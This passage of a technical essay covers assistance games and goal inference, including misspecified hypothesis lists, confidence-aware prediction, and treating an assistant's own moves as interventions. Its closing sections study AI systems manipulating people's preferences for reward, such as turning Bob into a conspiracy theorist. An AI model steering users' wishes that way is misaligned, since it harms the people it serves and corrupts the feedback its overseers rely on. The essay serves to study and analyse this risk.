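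The method also takes p_g as given. A smooth distribution such as a Gaussian helps because it gives every location some probability, including those slightly outside the expected area. But if p_g is centred on the wrong object, the planner will aim for that object, just as a classical planner would build the wrong word.

### What algorithms from 2026 add

Averaging costs over goals is exact if the partner's next move reveals the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of assistance games where the two players can ensure that it does. The assistant first models a person working alone, then a simple assistant that interprets that person's moves. Next it models a human who chooses moves with the simple assistant's interpretation in mind. Finally, it interprets the real partner's move as one chosen by that human. For games in the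 class, the paper proves that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. It also lets the assistant learn more than it could if it assumed that people act as though alone. The result makes exact assistance computationally feasible in some cases, but the test problem was a block-building task with two possible shapes, and the result does not deal with a third.

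Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a human and an assistant who play T rounds together. In each round the human sees a preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper's algorithms guarantee the players a total reward of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received, minus a shortfall that grows in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared rule linking sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows with √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which most complexity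 theorists believe is false.

These are the first such guarantees for efficient learning in repeated assistance games. The assistant's half of the method doesn't need a belief over preferences, because it learns which response to each human action earns high reward. But the assistant has to see the reward after every round, and the human has to follow the other half of the method. Neither condition held in the 2019 demonstration, where visitors gave the assistant no score for each move and played however they liked.

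### High confidence in a poor explanation

All the belief-based methods above rescale the belief over the listed candidates, so they share the flaw that let the belief in BED rise slightly when the partner completed BAT. Longer observation can make the problem worse. Suppose that the partner wants an unlisted word, and that every move they make has probability 0.06 under BED and 0.05 under RED. Both candidates explain the moves badly, but BED does so slightly less badly. Each move multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.06/0.05 = 1.2. From equal priors, the belief develops as follows:

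| Moves observed | Belief in BED | Probability of those moves under BED |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 0.86 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 20 | 0.97 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |

After twenty moves the odds are 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, which is a belief of 0.97. If the assistant then faced the earlier choice between passing and putting B on E, it would put B on E even if undoing the mistake took the partner seventy actions. Careful planning does not prevent this, because the plan is correct for that belief.

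Even under the correct goal, any long sequence of moves has a low probability if the partner has many reasonable options at each step, so the tiny probabilities in the last column don't by themselves prove that the list is wrong. Random choice gives a benchmark. With six blocks, a player never has more than six blocks to pick up or six places to put one, so a player choosing at random would make each move with probability at least 1/6. BED predicts the partner's moves at 0.06, much worse than guessing. Methods that add an entry for an unlisted goal make this kind of comparison.

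Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention the problem briefly. They leave out moves that make little sense under either shape, such as placing a block far from the others, and say that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and do nothing. That would be sensible, but a belief normalised over two shapes doesn't produce this response. If the move is improbable under both shapes but ten times as likely under one as under the other, the belief shifts towards the likelier shape.

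### Where belief settles when every candidate is wrong

The example follows a general pattern that statisticians have known about since the 1960s. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what happens to a Bayesian belief as data accumulate if none of the hypotheses is true. Let P be the actual distribution of the observations y, and Q_θ the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. Under Berk's conditions, the belief ends up confined to the hypotheses within the support of the prior that minimise

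D(P ‖ Q_θ) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q_θ(y))

This is the same divergence as before, now between actual and predicted observations. With two hypotheses, each observation adds log(Q₁(y)/Q₂(y)) to the log odds of the first against the second. By the law of large numbers, the average addition approaches D(P ‖ Q₂) − D(P ‖ Q₁), so if the first hypothesis has the smaller divergence, its odds grow exponentially. In the block example the difference is log 1.2, or about 0.18 per move.

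The growth depends only on the difference between the two divergences. Belief in the best candidate can therefore approach 1 at the same speed whether that candidate's divergence is 0.01 or 3, so an assistant can't treat a belief close to 1 as a sign that its best candidate is any good.

Berk's result requires the observations to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also restricts the likelihoods and parameter spaces in ways that Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, describes as rather strong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much larger families of hypotheses, but still with independent observations. Moves in a plan are not independent, because a player who has just picked up B will have to put it down next.

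Shalizi showed that a version of the result holds even when observations depend on one another. Belief then concentrates on the hypotheses whose divergence grows at the lowest long-run rate per observation. The proof requires the average log-likelihood per step to converge for every hypothesis, plus conditions linking the prior to the process that generates the data, one of which Shalizi admits is awkward to check. Long-run theorems also don't apply exactly to a game that ends after a dozen moves. The calculation for twenty moves doesn't rely on such a theorem, and it shows that the long-run behavior can appear quickly.

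According to Berk's abstract, several hypotheses may tie for the best fit, and belief may never converge on one of them. If two words fit equally well on average but differ from move to move, the log odds follow a random walk, and the assistant can keep switching indefinitely from confidence in one to confidence in the other. Jin (2026) proves in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* that when there is a continuum of best-fitting explanations, belief favours some over others. It tends towards those that require fewer exact coincidences and still fit fairly well when their parameters are slightly off. This preference for simple explanations doesn't help if even the best-fitting ones fit badly.

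An assistant's actions add a further complication because they change what the partner does next. Jin shows that a learner whose actions affect the data may never settle on one action, even when one of its hypotheses is correct.

### How far the 2019 complaint holds

If Freedman and colleagues meant uncertainty about which of several words the partner wants, their claim was too strong. Algorithms that planned with such uncertainty had existed since at least 2007, and they do not need the threshold that caused the problem in the block game. The computation they required was an obstacle, but the shortcuts available in 2014 already worked in small games with human players.

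The claim is much better supported for uncertainty about whether any of the listed goals is right. Fern and colleagues give the assistant the set of goals, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give both players the set Θ and a prior over it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list every goal and rescale the weights to add up to 1, and in Conkey and Hermans the goal distribution comes from outside the planner. A richer Θ would help, since it could include every word that the blocks can spell, but a larger list takes more computation to plan with and can still omit what the partner wants. Assistance games also assume that the human observes θ correctly, so lengthening the list would not account for a partner who has misread the card.

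## Allowing for a goal that is not on the list

An assistant that divides all its probability between BED and RED can't represent the possibility that the partner wants neither, so it can become 97% sure of a word that explains the partner's moves badly. Elhadad and colleagues write that recognising goals outside the list takes additional tools, such as novelty detection, goal discovery and generating hypotheses during the interaction. The simplest form of novelty detection assigns a probability to "none of these".

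### An entry for "other"

Suppose the assistant gives BED and RED a prior probability of 0.45 each and keeps 0.10 for "other". Applying Bayes' rule also requires the probability of each move under "other", which is hard to specify because a partner with an unknown word in mind could make almost any move. A simple solution is to treat every legal move as equally likely, so in a position with four legal moves, each has a probability of 0.25 under "other".

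The partner now makes a move that has a probability of only 0.05 under either listed word. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the move under that entry gives 0.0225 for BED, 0.0225 for RED and 0.025 for "other". These add up to 0.07, so the belief in "other" is 0.025/0.07, or about 0.36. A second move of the same kind raises it to 0.74, and a third to 0.93. Without the "other" entry, BED and RED would still have 0.5 each after three moves, and the belief would not show that both words fit the moves poorly.

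After n such moves, the odds in favour of "other" are

p / (1 − p) · (q / 0.05)ⁿ

where p is the prior for "other" and q is the probability that "other" gives to each observed move. Changing either number changes the result:

| Prior p | Probability q | After 1 move | After 2 moves | After 3 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
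| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The prior mostly affects how long detection takes. Cutting it from 0.10 to 0.01 delays detection by one or two moves, although a prior of exactly zero is equivalent to using the closed list. The choice of q matters more because it determines whether detection happens at all. A broad observation model covers many possible moves, so it gives each one little probability. If "other" spreads its probability evenly over twenty moves, each gets 0.05, the same as under BED and RED, and the belief in "other" never changes. If it spreads its probability over more moves than that, every surprising move lowers that belief.

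The same "other" entry would have helped in the earlier case, where the partner completed BAT but the belief in BED still rose to 0.85. If "other" had a prior of 0.10 and a likelihood fixed at 0.5 (the value Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives when the actions count neither for nor against a goal), the last move would raise its probability from 0.22 to 0.54 and lower BED's from 0.66 to 0.39.

To plan with this belief, the assistant also needs an estimate of how many actions each of its moves would save or lose if the partner wants something else. It can't calculate that number for a word it doesn't know, but it can assume one. In the earlier choice between passing and putting B on E, BED was four times as probable as RED, and putting B on E saved an average of 1.2 actions. If a partner with some other word would lose two actions moving B out of the way, passing becomes the better choice once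 the probability of "other" exceeds 0.375.

### Inferring β along with the goal

An assistant can also detect a poor list without adding anything to it, by treating the rationality coefficient β as unknown. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone that had to fly across a room without hitting a person walking there. Their model gives each of the person's actions u the probability

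P(u | x; β, g) = exp(β · Q(x, u; g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, u′; g)), summed over all available actions u′

Q(x, u; g) is the value of taking action u at position x for someone heading to destination g. Researchers usually take a low β to mean that the person is careless. Fisac and colleagues took it to mean that the model explains the person's behavior badly, whatever the reason, and renamed β "model confidence". The drone used Bayes' rule to update the probability of every pair of β and g, with about ten values of β.

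In the block game, when β is zero, every move is equally probable whether the word is BED or RED. The uniform "other" made the same prediction, so a low value of β serves the same purpose as "other". In the earlier example, each of twenty moves had a probability of 0.06 under BED and 0.05 under RED. If the assistant puts half of its prior on β = 0, where each move has a probability of 0.25, its belief in BED never rises above 0.51, and nearly all the probability ends up on β = 0. Its belief about the words is then much the same as before the first move, so the assistant has to check its belief about β to notice the change.

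Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them past a simulated drone. In one set, people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. A drone that inferred β generally kept further from them than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, and it arrived sooner. In another set, people visited two destinations on the drone's list and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the list. All three drones kept similar distances from the person, but the one that inferred β finished several seconds faster.

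Computation limited this approach for some years, and demonstrations involved slow robots and at most two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor to produce predictions 125 times a second. They report a 300-fold speed-up over equivalent methods on an ordinary processor. Their robot still chooses from a finite list of destinations, such as the positions of items in a grocery shop.

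### Learning less from a correction that fits nothing

Fisac and colleagues' drone only had to stay out of a person's way, so it could give them more room when its confidence fell. An assistant that learns from its partner has the harder task of deciding how much to learn from behaviour it can't explain. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, using a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes on the arm to correct it.

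The arm's objective is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm onto a new path, the usual method adjusts the weights to favour the features of that path. Suppose the person wants the arm to stay further from their body, but distance from people isn't one of the features. If the push also happens to bring the cup closer to the table, the robot learns to carry the cup low, which the person never asked for.

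To avoid this, Bobu and colleagues compare the push with the easiest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A person who really wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down. If they push mostly sideways, they were probably trying to change something else. Under an approximation that replaces the sum over all possible pushes with a bell curve, the probability of the observed push is proportional to

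β^(k/2) · exp(−β(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the list of torques that the push puts on the arm's joints, and ‖u‖², the sum of their squares, measures the person's effort. The easiest push with the same effect on the known features is u\*, and ‖u\*‖² is its effort. The number of dimensions of a push is k, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. To find the β that makes the observed push most probable, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

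k / (2β) − (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) = 0

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Suppose the easiest way to lower the cup by some amount takes an effort of 4. If the person's push took 4.5, β̂ is 7/(2 × 0.5) = 7. If they pushed mostly sideways and used an effort of 18 for the same change in height, β̂ is 7/(2 × 14) = 0.25. Because the formula uses the difference between the two efforts, not their ratio, a strong push scores lower than a gentle one in the same direction. If the arm responds in proportion, doubling the force of the first push would double the change in height. The push would then take an effort of 18, the easiest way would take 16, and β̂ would fall to 1.75.

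A value of β̂ therefore means little by itself, and Bobu and colleagues calibrated it with pushes whose purpose they knew. From these they estimated how often each value occurs when a push is relevant, meaning that it concerns a feature the robot knows about, and how often when it is not. Bayes' rule turns a new β̂ into a probability of relevance, and the robot updates its weights θ̂ by

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α · w · (Φ_new − Φ_old)

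Φ_new and Φ_old are the features of the path after and before the push, and α sets the size of a normal update. The factor w, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the push is relevant, given β̂ and how well each explanation fits the new features. For example, suppose the robot starts from even odds and both explanations fit the features equally well. If a β̂ of 7 is nine times as common among relevant pushes as among irrelevant ones, the robot makes 90% of the normal update after the efficient push. If a β̂ of 0.25 is nine times as common among irrelevant pushes as among relevant ones, it makes 10% of the normal update after the inefficient push.

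The possibility that the push is irrelevant works as an "other" hypothesis here. Its observation model is a bell curve centred on the features of the robot's current path, and its width matters just as q did in the block game. In a longer paper discussed below, Bobu and colleagues show that if the curve is extremely wide or extremely narrow, the hypothesis gives almost no probability to any real push, so the robot treats every correction as relevant. They set the width using calibration data and had no automatic way to choose it.

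In the first of two studies in their 2018 paper, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm once to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The robot didn't learn during these trials. Afterwards, they calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about different sets of features. The estimates were significantly higher for pushes meant to change a feature in the set (p = 0.0017). The other pushes also changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things that nobody intended.

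In the second study, which had a two-by-two design, 12 people corrected the arm as it learned. The robot either scaled its updates by relevance or always made the full update, and the correction concerned a feature that either was or wasn't on the robot's list. Bobu and colleagues measured regret, the difference in features between the path the robot took and the path it should have taken. Scaling reduced regret when the feature wasn't on the list (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference when it was (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with scaling (p = 0.0046), but they didn't feel the robot understood the task better (p = 0.46). One would expect both responses, since the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it the missing feature.

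Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the approach to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot doesn't have to respond to a demonstration immediately, so it can keep a full joint belief over the weights and β. The researchers used 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and gave all the sets of weights the same overall size. Otherwise, doubling the weights and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged, and β would have no fixed meaning.

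Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to carry a cup past a laptop while keeping it away from the laptop. The robot had a feature for distance from the laptop, and ten of the demonstrations produced high confidence in the correct weights. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The researchers suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask when every hypothesis has a low β.

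### Generating new candidates

Even with a reliable warning that the list is wrong, the assistant can't help again until it has a candidate goal that explains what the partner has been doing. People seem to find one quickly, and Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, modelled how they might do it. In their Block Words experiment, people watched someone stack lettered blocks and tried to guess the word.

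The model first proposes words, using statistics on which parts of a goal tend to occur together. It then uses Bayes' rule to weigh each word by how well a plan for spelling it fits the player's moves. If a player has stacked THER, for example, the model might propose MOTHER, FATHER and OTHER without considering the rest of the dictionary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that this predicted people's guesses better than exact inference over hundreds of words, and reproduced some of the mistakes people make when the early letters suggest the wrong word. It was about as accurate as exact inference at identifying the player's word, with far less computation. The study modelled human guessing, so no assistant acted on the model's proposals.

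Unlike words, meals and requests in conversation don't come from a dictionary. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the assistance game to cover them by replacing the single hidden θ with a set of goals in ordinary language, whose number and content can change. Standard planning methods don't apply to such a set, so the paper proposes an approximation called GOOD. GOOD has a language model play the user under each candidate goal, uses the resulting likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and adds and removes candidates as the conversation continues.

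GOOD learns only from what people say. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine speech with observed actions in a system called BALI, for Bidirectional Action-Language Inference. A person who is about to cook might tell the robot "I want something sweet and healthy" and then fetch some oats. At each step, a language model summarises the interaction in a sentence, lists plausible dishes, and scores them against the person's actions and preferences. It drops dishes that no longer fit and adds new ones that do. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and scores each possible action a by

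S(a) = Σ w_g · F_g(a) + Σ w_l · F_l(a)

F_g(a) measures how strongly candidate dish g supports action a, F_l(a) does the same for stated preference l, and the w terms are adjustable weights. The robot takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. It can also ask a question when its uncertainty is high enough to justify interrupting. Adding up support from several candidates resembles the necessities rule of 2019. But BALI uses the totals to choose actions rather than to form a goal, so it never has to plan for a dish with contradictory requirements.

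Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions based on 30 recipes, which took about 23 steps on average. In the open version of the test, the robot didn't have the list of recipes. A mistake was a step that the recipe didn't need, and accuracy was the share of steps at which the robot's guess was right:

| Method without a list of recipes | Mistakes per session | Top guess correct | Correct dish in top three |
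|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language model alone | 11.40 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, smaller model | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.12 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

Without questions, BALI's top guess was right only slightly more often than GOOD's, but BALI made far fewer mistakes, so a better top guess was evidently not its main advantage. A robot that has the correct dish among its top three can still choose actions that suit all three. Most of the improvement in BALI's top guess came from asking questions, about two per session.

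When Ghose and colleagues gave BALI the 30 recipes but didn't let it ask questions, its mistakes fell from 4.90 to 1.92 per session, so working without the list added about three steps. With the list, questions and a stored collection of ways to cook each recipe, it made no mistakes. But the correct dish was in its top three less often with the list alone (88.9%) than without it (98.1%). One possible reason is that a free description such as "fruit parfait" can match the correct dish more loosely than a choice among 30 similar recipes.

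The timing results are harder to accept. For the open test with questions, Ghose and colleagues report that the last wrong guess came 6–7% of the way through a session on average. If so, the top guess should have been right at more than 90% of steps, but they report 75–79%. The mistake counts don't depend on this timing.

The test also leaves out the hardest unlisted goals. All 30 recipes were ordinary pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits, which any language model can suggest. A private family recipe would be harder for BALI to infer. At any moment BALI still divides its belief among the dishes it has proposed, so, like an assistant with a fixed list, it can become confident in the best candidate even when all of them are poor. An "other" entry might help by showing when to ask the language model for more candidates. Bobu and colleagues similarly suggested in 2020 that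 a robot could switch to a richer set of hypotheses when it has low confidence in all its current hypotheses.

Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot arm and members of their research group. A participant who wanted "something quick" started a smoothie, and the robot began blending before all the ingredients were there. In another trial, the robot asked whether the participant would use a pan or a bowl, correctly inferred from the answer that the goal was a salad, and then made one unwanted move with the oil. The robot took 12–14 seconds to decide on each step. These trials show that the system can run outside a simulation, but three trials are too few to tell how well it works.

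### A clumsy partner or an unlisted goal

A serious objection to detecting unlisted goals through surprising behaviour is that a partner who wants BED but plays badly also makes moves that fit neither BED nor RED. The belief in "other" rises and the estimate of β falls, as they would if the partner wanted BAT. BALI's simulated cooks never made mistakes, so its results don't address this objection. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that their method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people act.

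The distinction between clumsiness and an unlisted goal hardly matters for a drone avoiding a pedestrian, because both call for more distance. It matters a great deal for an assistant, because a clumsy partner who wants BED needs more help building it, while a partner who wants BAT needs the assistant to stop building BED. An assistant that does less whenever it is surprised will therefore give the least help to clumsy partners, who need it most.

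The partner's next moves can help to separate the two. With the same priors as before, if a partner who wants BED wastes one move, the belief in "other" rises from 0.10 to 0.36. If they then make two sensible moves, each with a probability of 0.8 under BED, 0.05 under RED and 0.25 under "other", the belief in "other" falls to 0.25 and then to 0.10, and the belief in BED reaches 0.90. If the partner wanted BAT, more of the later moves would also be surprising. Watching later moves doesn't help with a partner who always plays badly, but the assistant could compare their play with earlier games in which it knew the word. For example, someone who always wastes every third move probably still wants a word on the list when they waste another.

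A better sign of an unlisted goal is that the surprising moves all lead towards the same word. Moves towards BAT make sense once BAT is a candidate, whereas random slips rarely fit any one word well. But with enough candidates, some word will fit almost any short sequence. Suppose the assistant splits its 0.10 for "other" equally between a partner who moves at random and 200 further words. If one of those words gives each observed move a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for random play, each move multiplies its odds against random play by 3.2. The word still needs five moves to overtake the random explanation, because it starts with only 1/200 of that explanation's prior probability. If there were only ten further words, it would need two moves. Bobu and colleagues argue similarly that robots with richer sets of hypotheses require more data, and more varied data, before anyone can tell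 that all the hypotheses are wrong.

Their own demonstrations illustrate both kinds of confusion. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, the mathematically best path dropped to table height at once and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt natural. Any one of these demonstrations looked like a poor attempt at a known goal because the robot's model of a good demonstration was odd, not because the people were clumsy. Combining all 12 made up for this and led to the right feature with fairly high confidence.

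In the other case, people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, and some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence was low for paths that didn't avoid the laptop. Combining all 12 lowered the robot's confidence that people cared about the laptop but didn't eliminate the mistaken inference. Demonstrations from other starting positions, where avoiding one's body and avoiding the laptop require different paths, would better distinguish the two goals.

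In the block game, the partner's goal can be missing from the list without any measure of surprise detecting it in time. If the partner wants OTHER and the list contains MOTHER, every move towards OTHER is also a good move towards MOTHER. The belief in MOTHER rises, β stays high, and nothing triggers the system to generate a new candidate. The first sign of the error is that the partner stops after placing O, and by then the assistant may already have put M on top.

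## Separating the assistant's own effects from the evidence

An assistant that puts M on top of its partner's OTHER will become more confident that the goal is MOTHER if it infers the goal from the letters on the table or, like the 2019 assistant, counts its own moves as evidence.

Doing nothing can have the same effect. Suppose the word is BED or RAT and the partner has just picked up R, which they would do for either word, so the belief is 0.5 for each. The assistant isn't sure how to help and passes. An ideal assistant that knew the word was BED would probably have picked up B, and would have passed with a probability of only 0.2. If the word was RAT, the partner would only have to put R on A, so an ideal assistant would have passed with a probability of 0.9. An assistant that treats its own pass as evidence gets

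P(RAT | pass) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The assistant passed because it was unsure, and now it is fairly confident that the partner needs no help, which is a reason to pass again. With the same probabilities, a second pass raises its belief in RAT to 0.95 and a third to 0.99, even if the partner's actions all fit both words equally well.

### Actions as interventions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against this mistake in their 2024 paper on CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), the assistant that can work out which red key a person means. CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind, with moves for both players. Leaving aside what the person says, an outside observer of such a team could use the moves of both:

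P(g | a^H, a^R) ∝ P(g) · Π P(a^H | s, g) · P(a^R | s, g)

Here a^H is a move by the human, a^R is a move by the assistant, and s is the state in which they make it. The assistant can't use this formula for itself, because it didn't choose its moves from the person's plan. It chose them from its own guess about the goal. CLIPS therefore drops the last factor:

P(g | a^H, do(a^R)) ∝ P(g) · Π P(a^H | s, g)

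The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It marks an action as an intervention, meaning that someone set it from outside, so it carries no information about its usual causes. In the example, the belief stays at 0.5 after any number of passes. The assistant's moves still matter through s, because the formula evaluates each of the partner's moves given the table as it stood at the time.

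The same rule follows from ordinary probability. An assistant that doesn't know the word is equally likely to pass whether the word is BED or RAT, so the probability of passing cancels out of Bayes' rule. The error comes from using the probabilities for an assistant that knows the goal. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model avoids this error because it updates the belief only on the partner's actions.

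Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the general error "self-delusion". In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model has learned from an expert who always knew where the prize was, but the model doesn't know, so it picks at random. If it treats its own pick like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, whichever box it picked. If it treats the pick as an intervention, it correctly gives the prize a probability of one half until it sees inside the box. A system can therefore learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

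Some models of teamwork count an agent's own moves as evidence. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) modelled an outside observer who uses both players' moves, and its guesses closely matched those of human onlookers (a correlation of 0.96). They thought the model would also suit an assistant inside the team, in line with an approach called "Imagined We", in which each member infers the shared goal that best explains what the team has done so far. The 2024 paper, which has the same two lead authors, says that such reasoning can go wrong for an assistant, because a partner who already wants BED isn't helped if the team converges on RAT. The approach makes more sense for a team that has yet to settle on a goal, since members who treat their own moves as evidence will tend to converge on one.

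### How CLIPS performed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid puzzle, where coloured keys open the doors to four gems, and on 25 household problems such as laying a table. In each one, a person took some actions and gave an instruction, and CLIPS had to infer the goal and help. They also showed the puzzle problems to 100 people, who judged 15 each. The scores below are the average probability given to the true goal:

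| Method | Grid puzzle | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – |
| GPT-4V (an OpenAI model of the time) | 0.29 | – |

In the puzzle, the alternatives whose plan lengths the paper reports took 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as CLIPS to reach the person's goal.

These results are good evidence for combining speech with actions, but they don't test the intervention rule. To give CLIPS the same information as the human raters, the researchers fixed its belief before it made its first move, so its own moves could not distort that belief. The paper also reports no comparison of the two formulas. A proper test would let the assistant keep updating its belief while it acts, once with each formula. Without such a test, the case for the rule rests on the probability argument, which is sound, but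 the size of the practical benefit is unknown.

### When the partner reacts

Dropping the assistant's moves from the evidence still leaves the partner's reactions to them. Suppose the assistant thinks the partner is equally likely to want BED or RED, and it puts R on E, which completes RED. The partner then passes. Under the assistant's observation model, the probability of a pass is 0.9 if the partner wants RED and 0.1 if the partner wants BED, since a partner who wants BED would usually take R off again. The assistant's belief in RED therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

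But a partner who wants BED might leave the mistake uncorrected for a turn out of politeness, or to see what the assistant is trying to do. If half of such partners would pass, the belief in RED should rise only to 0.64. The assistant followed the intervention rule correctly but still became too confident in RED, because its model leaves out how people respond to an assistant.

A better observation model has the form P(a^H | s, g, h), where h is the history of the assistant's moves. The model has to account for people who wait, copy the assistant, undo its work or leave part of the task to it. CLIPS assumes that the person expects the assistant to follow the same joint plan, so it doesn't explain well the actions of someone who has noticed that the assistant is doing something else.

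The assistant may also change what the partner wants. Say that 30% of partners who want BED decide, on seeing RED finished, that RED will do. The model then also needs P(g′ | g, s, a^R), the probability that the goal changes from g to g′ after the assistant's move. Before the partner responds, the probability that they now want RED has already gone up from 0.5 to 0.65. Assume again that those who now want RED pass with a probability of 0.9 and those who still want BED pass half the time. After a pass, there are three possibilities:

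| Wanted at first | Wants now | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| RED | RED | 0.59 |
| BED | RED | 0.18 |
| BED | BED | 0.23 |

The assistant can be 77% sure that its partner wants RED now, but only 59% sure that the partner wanted RED before the assistant interfered. A model that stores only the current goal can't represent this difference, and an assistant scored on matching the current goal gets credit for partners whose goals it changed.

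*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if what it learns depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Learning the partner's word would meet this definition if the word were printed on a sealed card, but not if the partner settles for whatever is on the table. The paper warns that an agent that learns what people want while also trying to achieve it can get better feedback by manipulating them. It proposes a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. In one version for the block game, the assistant would aim for the word that the partner would have spelled if the assistant had passed every turn. It would then work from the 59% instead of the 77%.

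### Goals that the assistant can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim for when it can change what a person wants. Their model extends the Markov decision process with a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which determines how they evaluate each outcome. Each action can change both the world and θ, according to

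T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

They say that a system influences a person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. They also assume that the system knows θ and how it changes, so the difficulties they find would remain even if goal inference were perfect.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates them and scores them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the same content at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of his scores at each step, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore always convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the person's average long-run satisfaction would be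 sufficiently higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring it about. In the block game, RAT takes two actions and BED takes four, so an assistant rewarded for satisfying its partner quickly would benefit from making them fond of RAT.

One might expect the problem to go away if the system always served the person's original wishes. Carroll and colleagues answer with Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is. They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

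| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converts Bob |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Traps Derek and can block later changes of mind |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Can still trap Derek and gives up on improving his preferences |
| The person at each moment, with all influence banned | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
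| The person now, looking one step ahead | Rewards clickbait, whose costs come later |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The last objective is their own proposal, and it also requires that no version of the person could do better without another doing worse. It is attractive for an assistant because it allows influence that every version would welcome. But it relies heavily on inaction as a baseline, which is awkward in the block game because passing also affects the partner. A partner whose assistant never moves may give up on a long word and spell a short one.

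These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that you can't tell from the mathematics whether an influence is bad. If the content Bob hated at first were music lessons, the numbers could be the same, and many people would approve of the result.

### Steering a partner to reveal a goal

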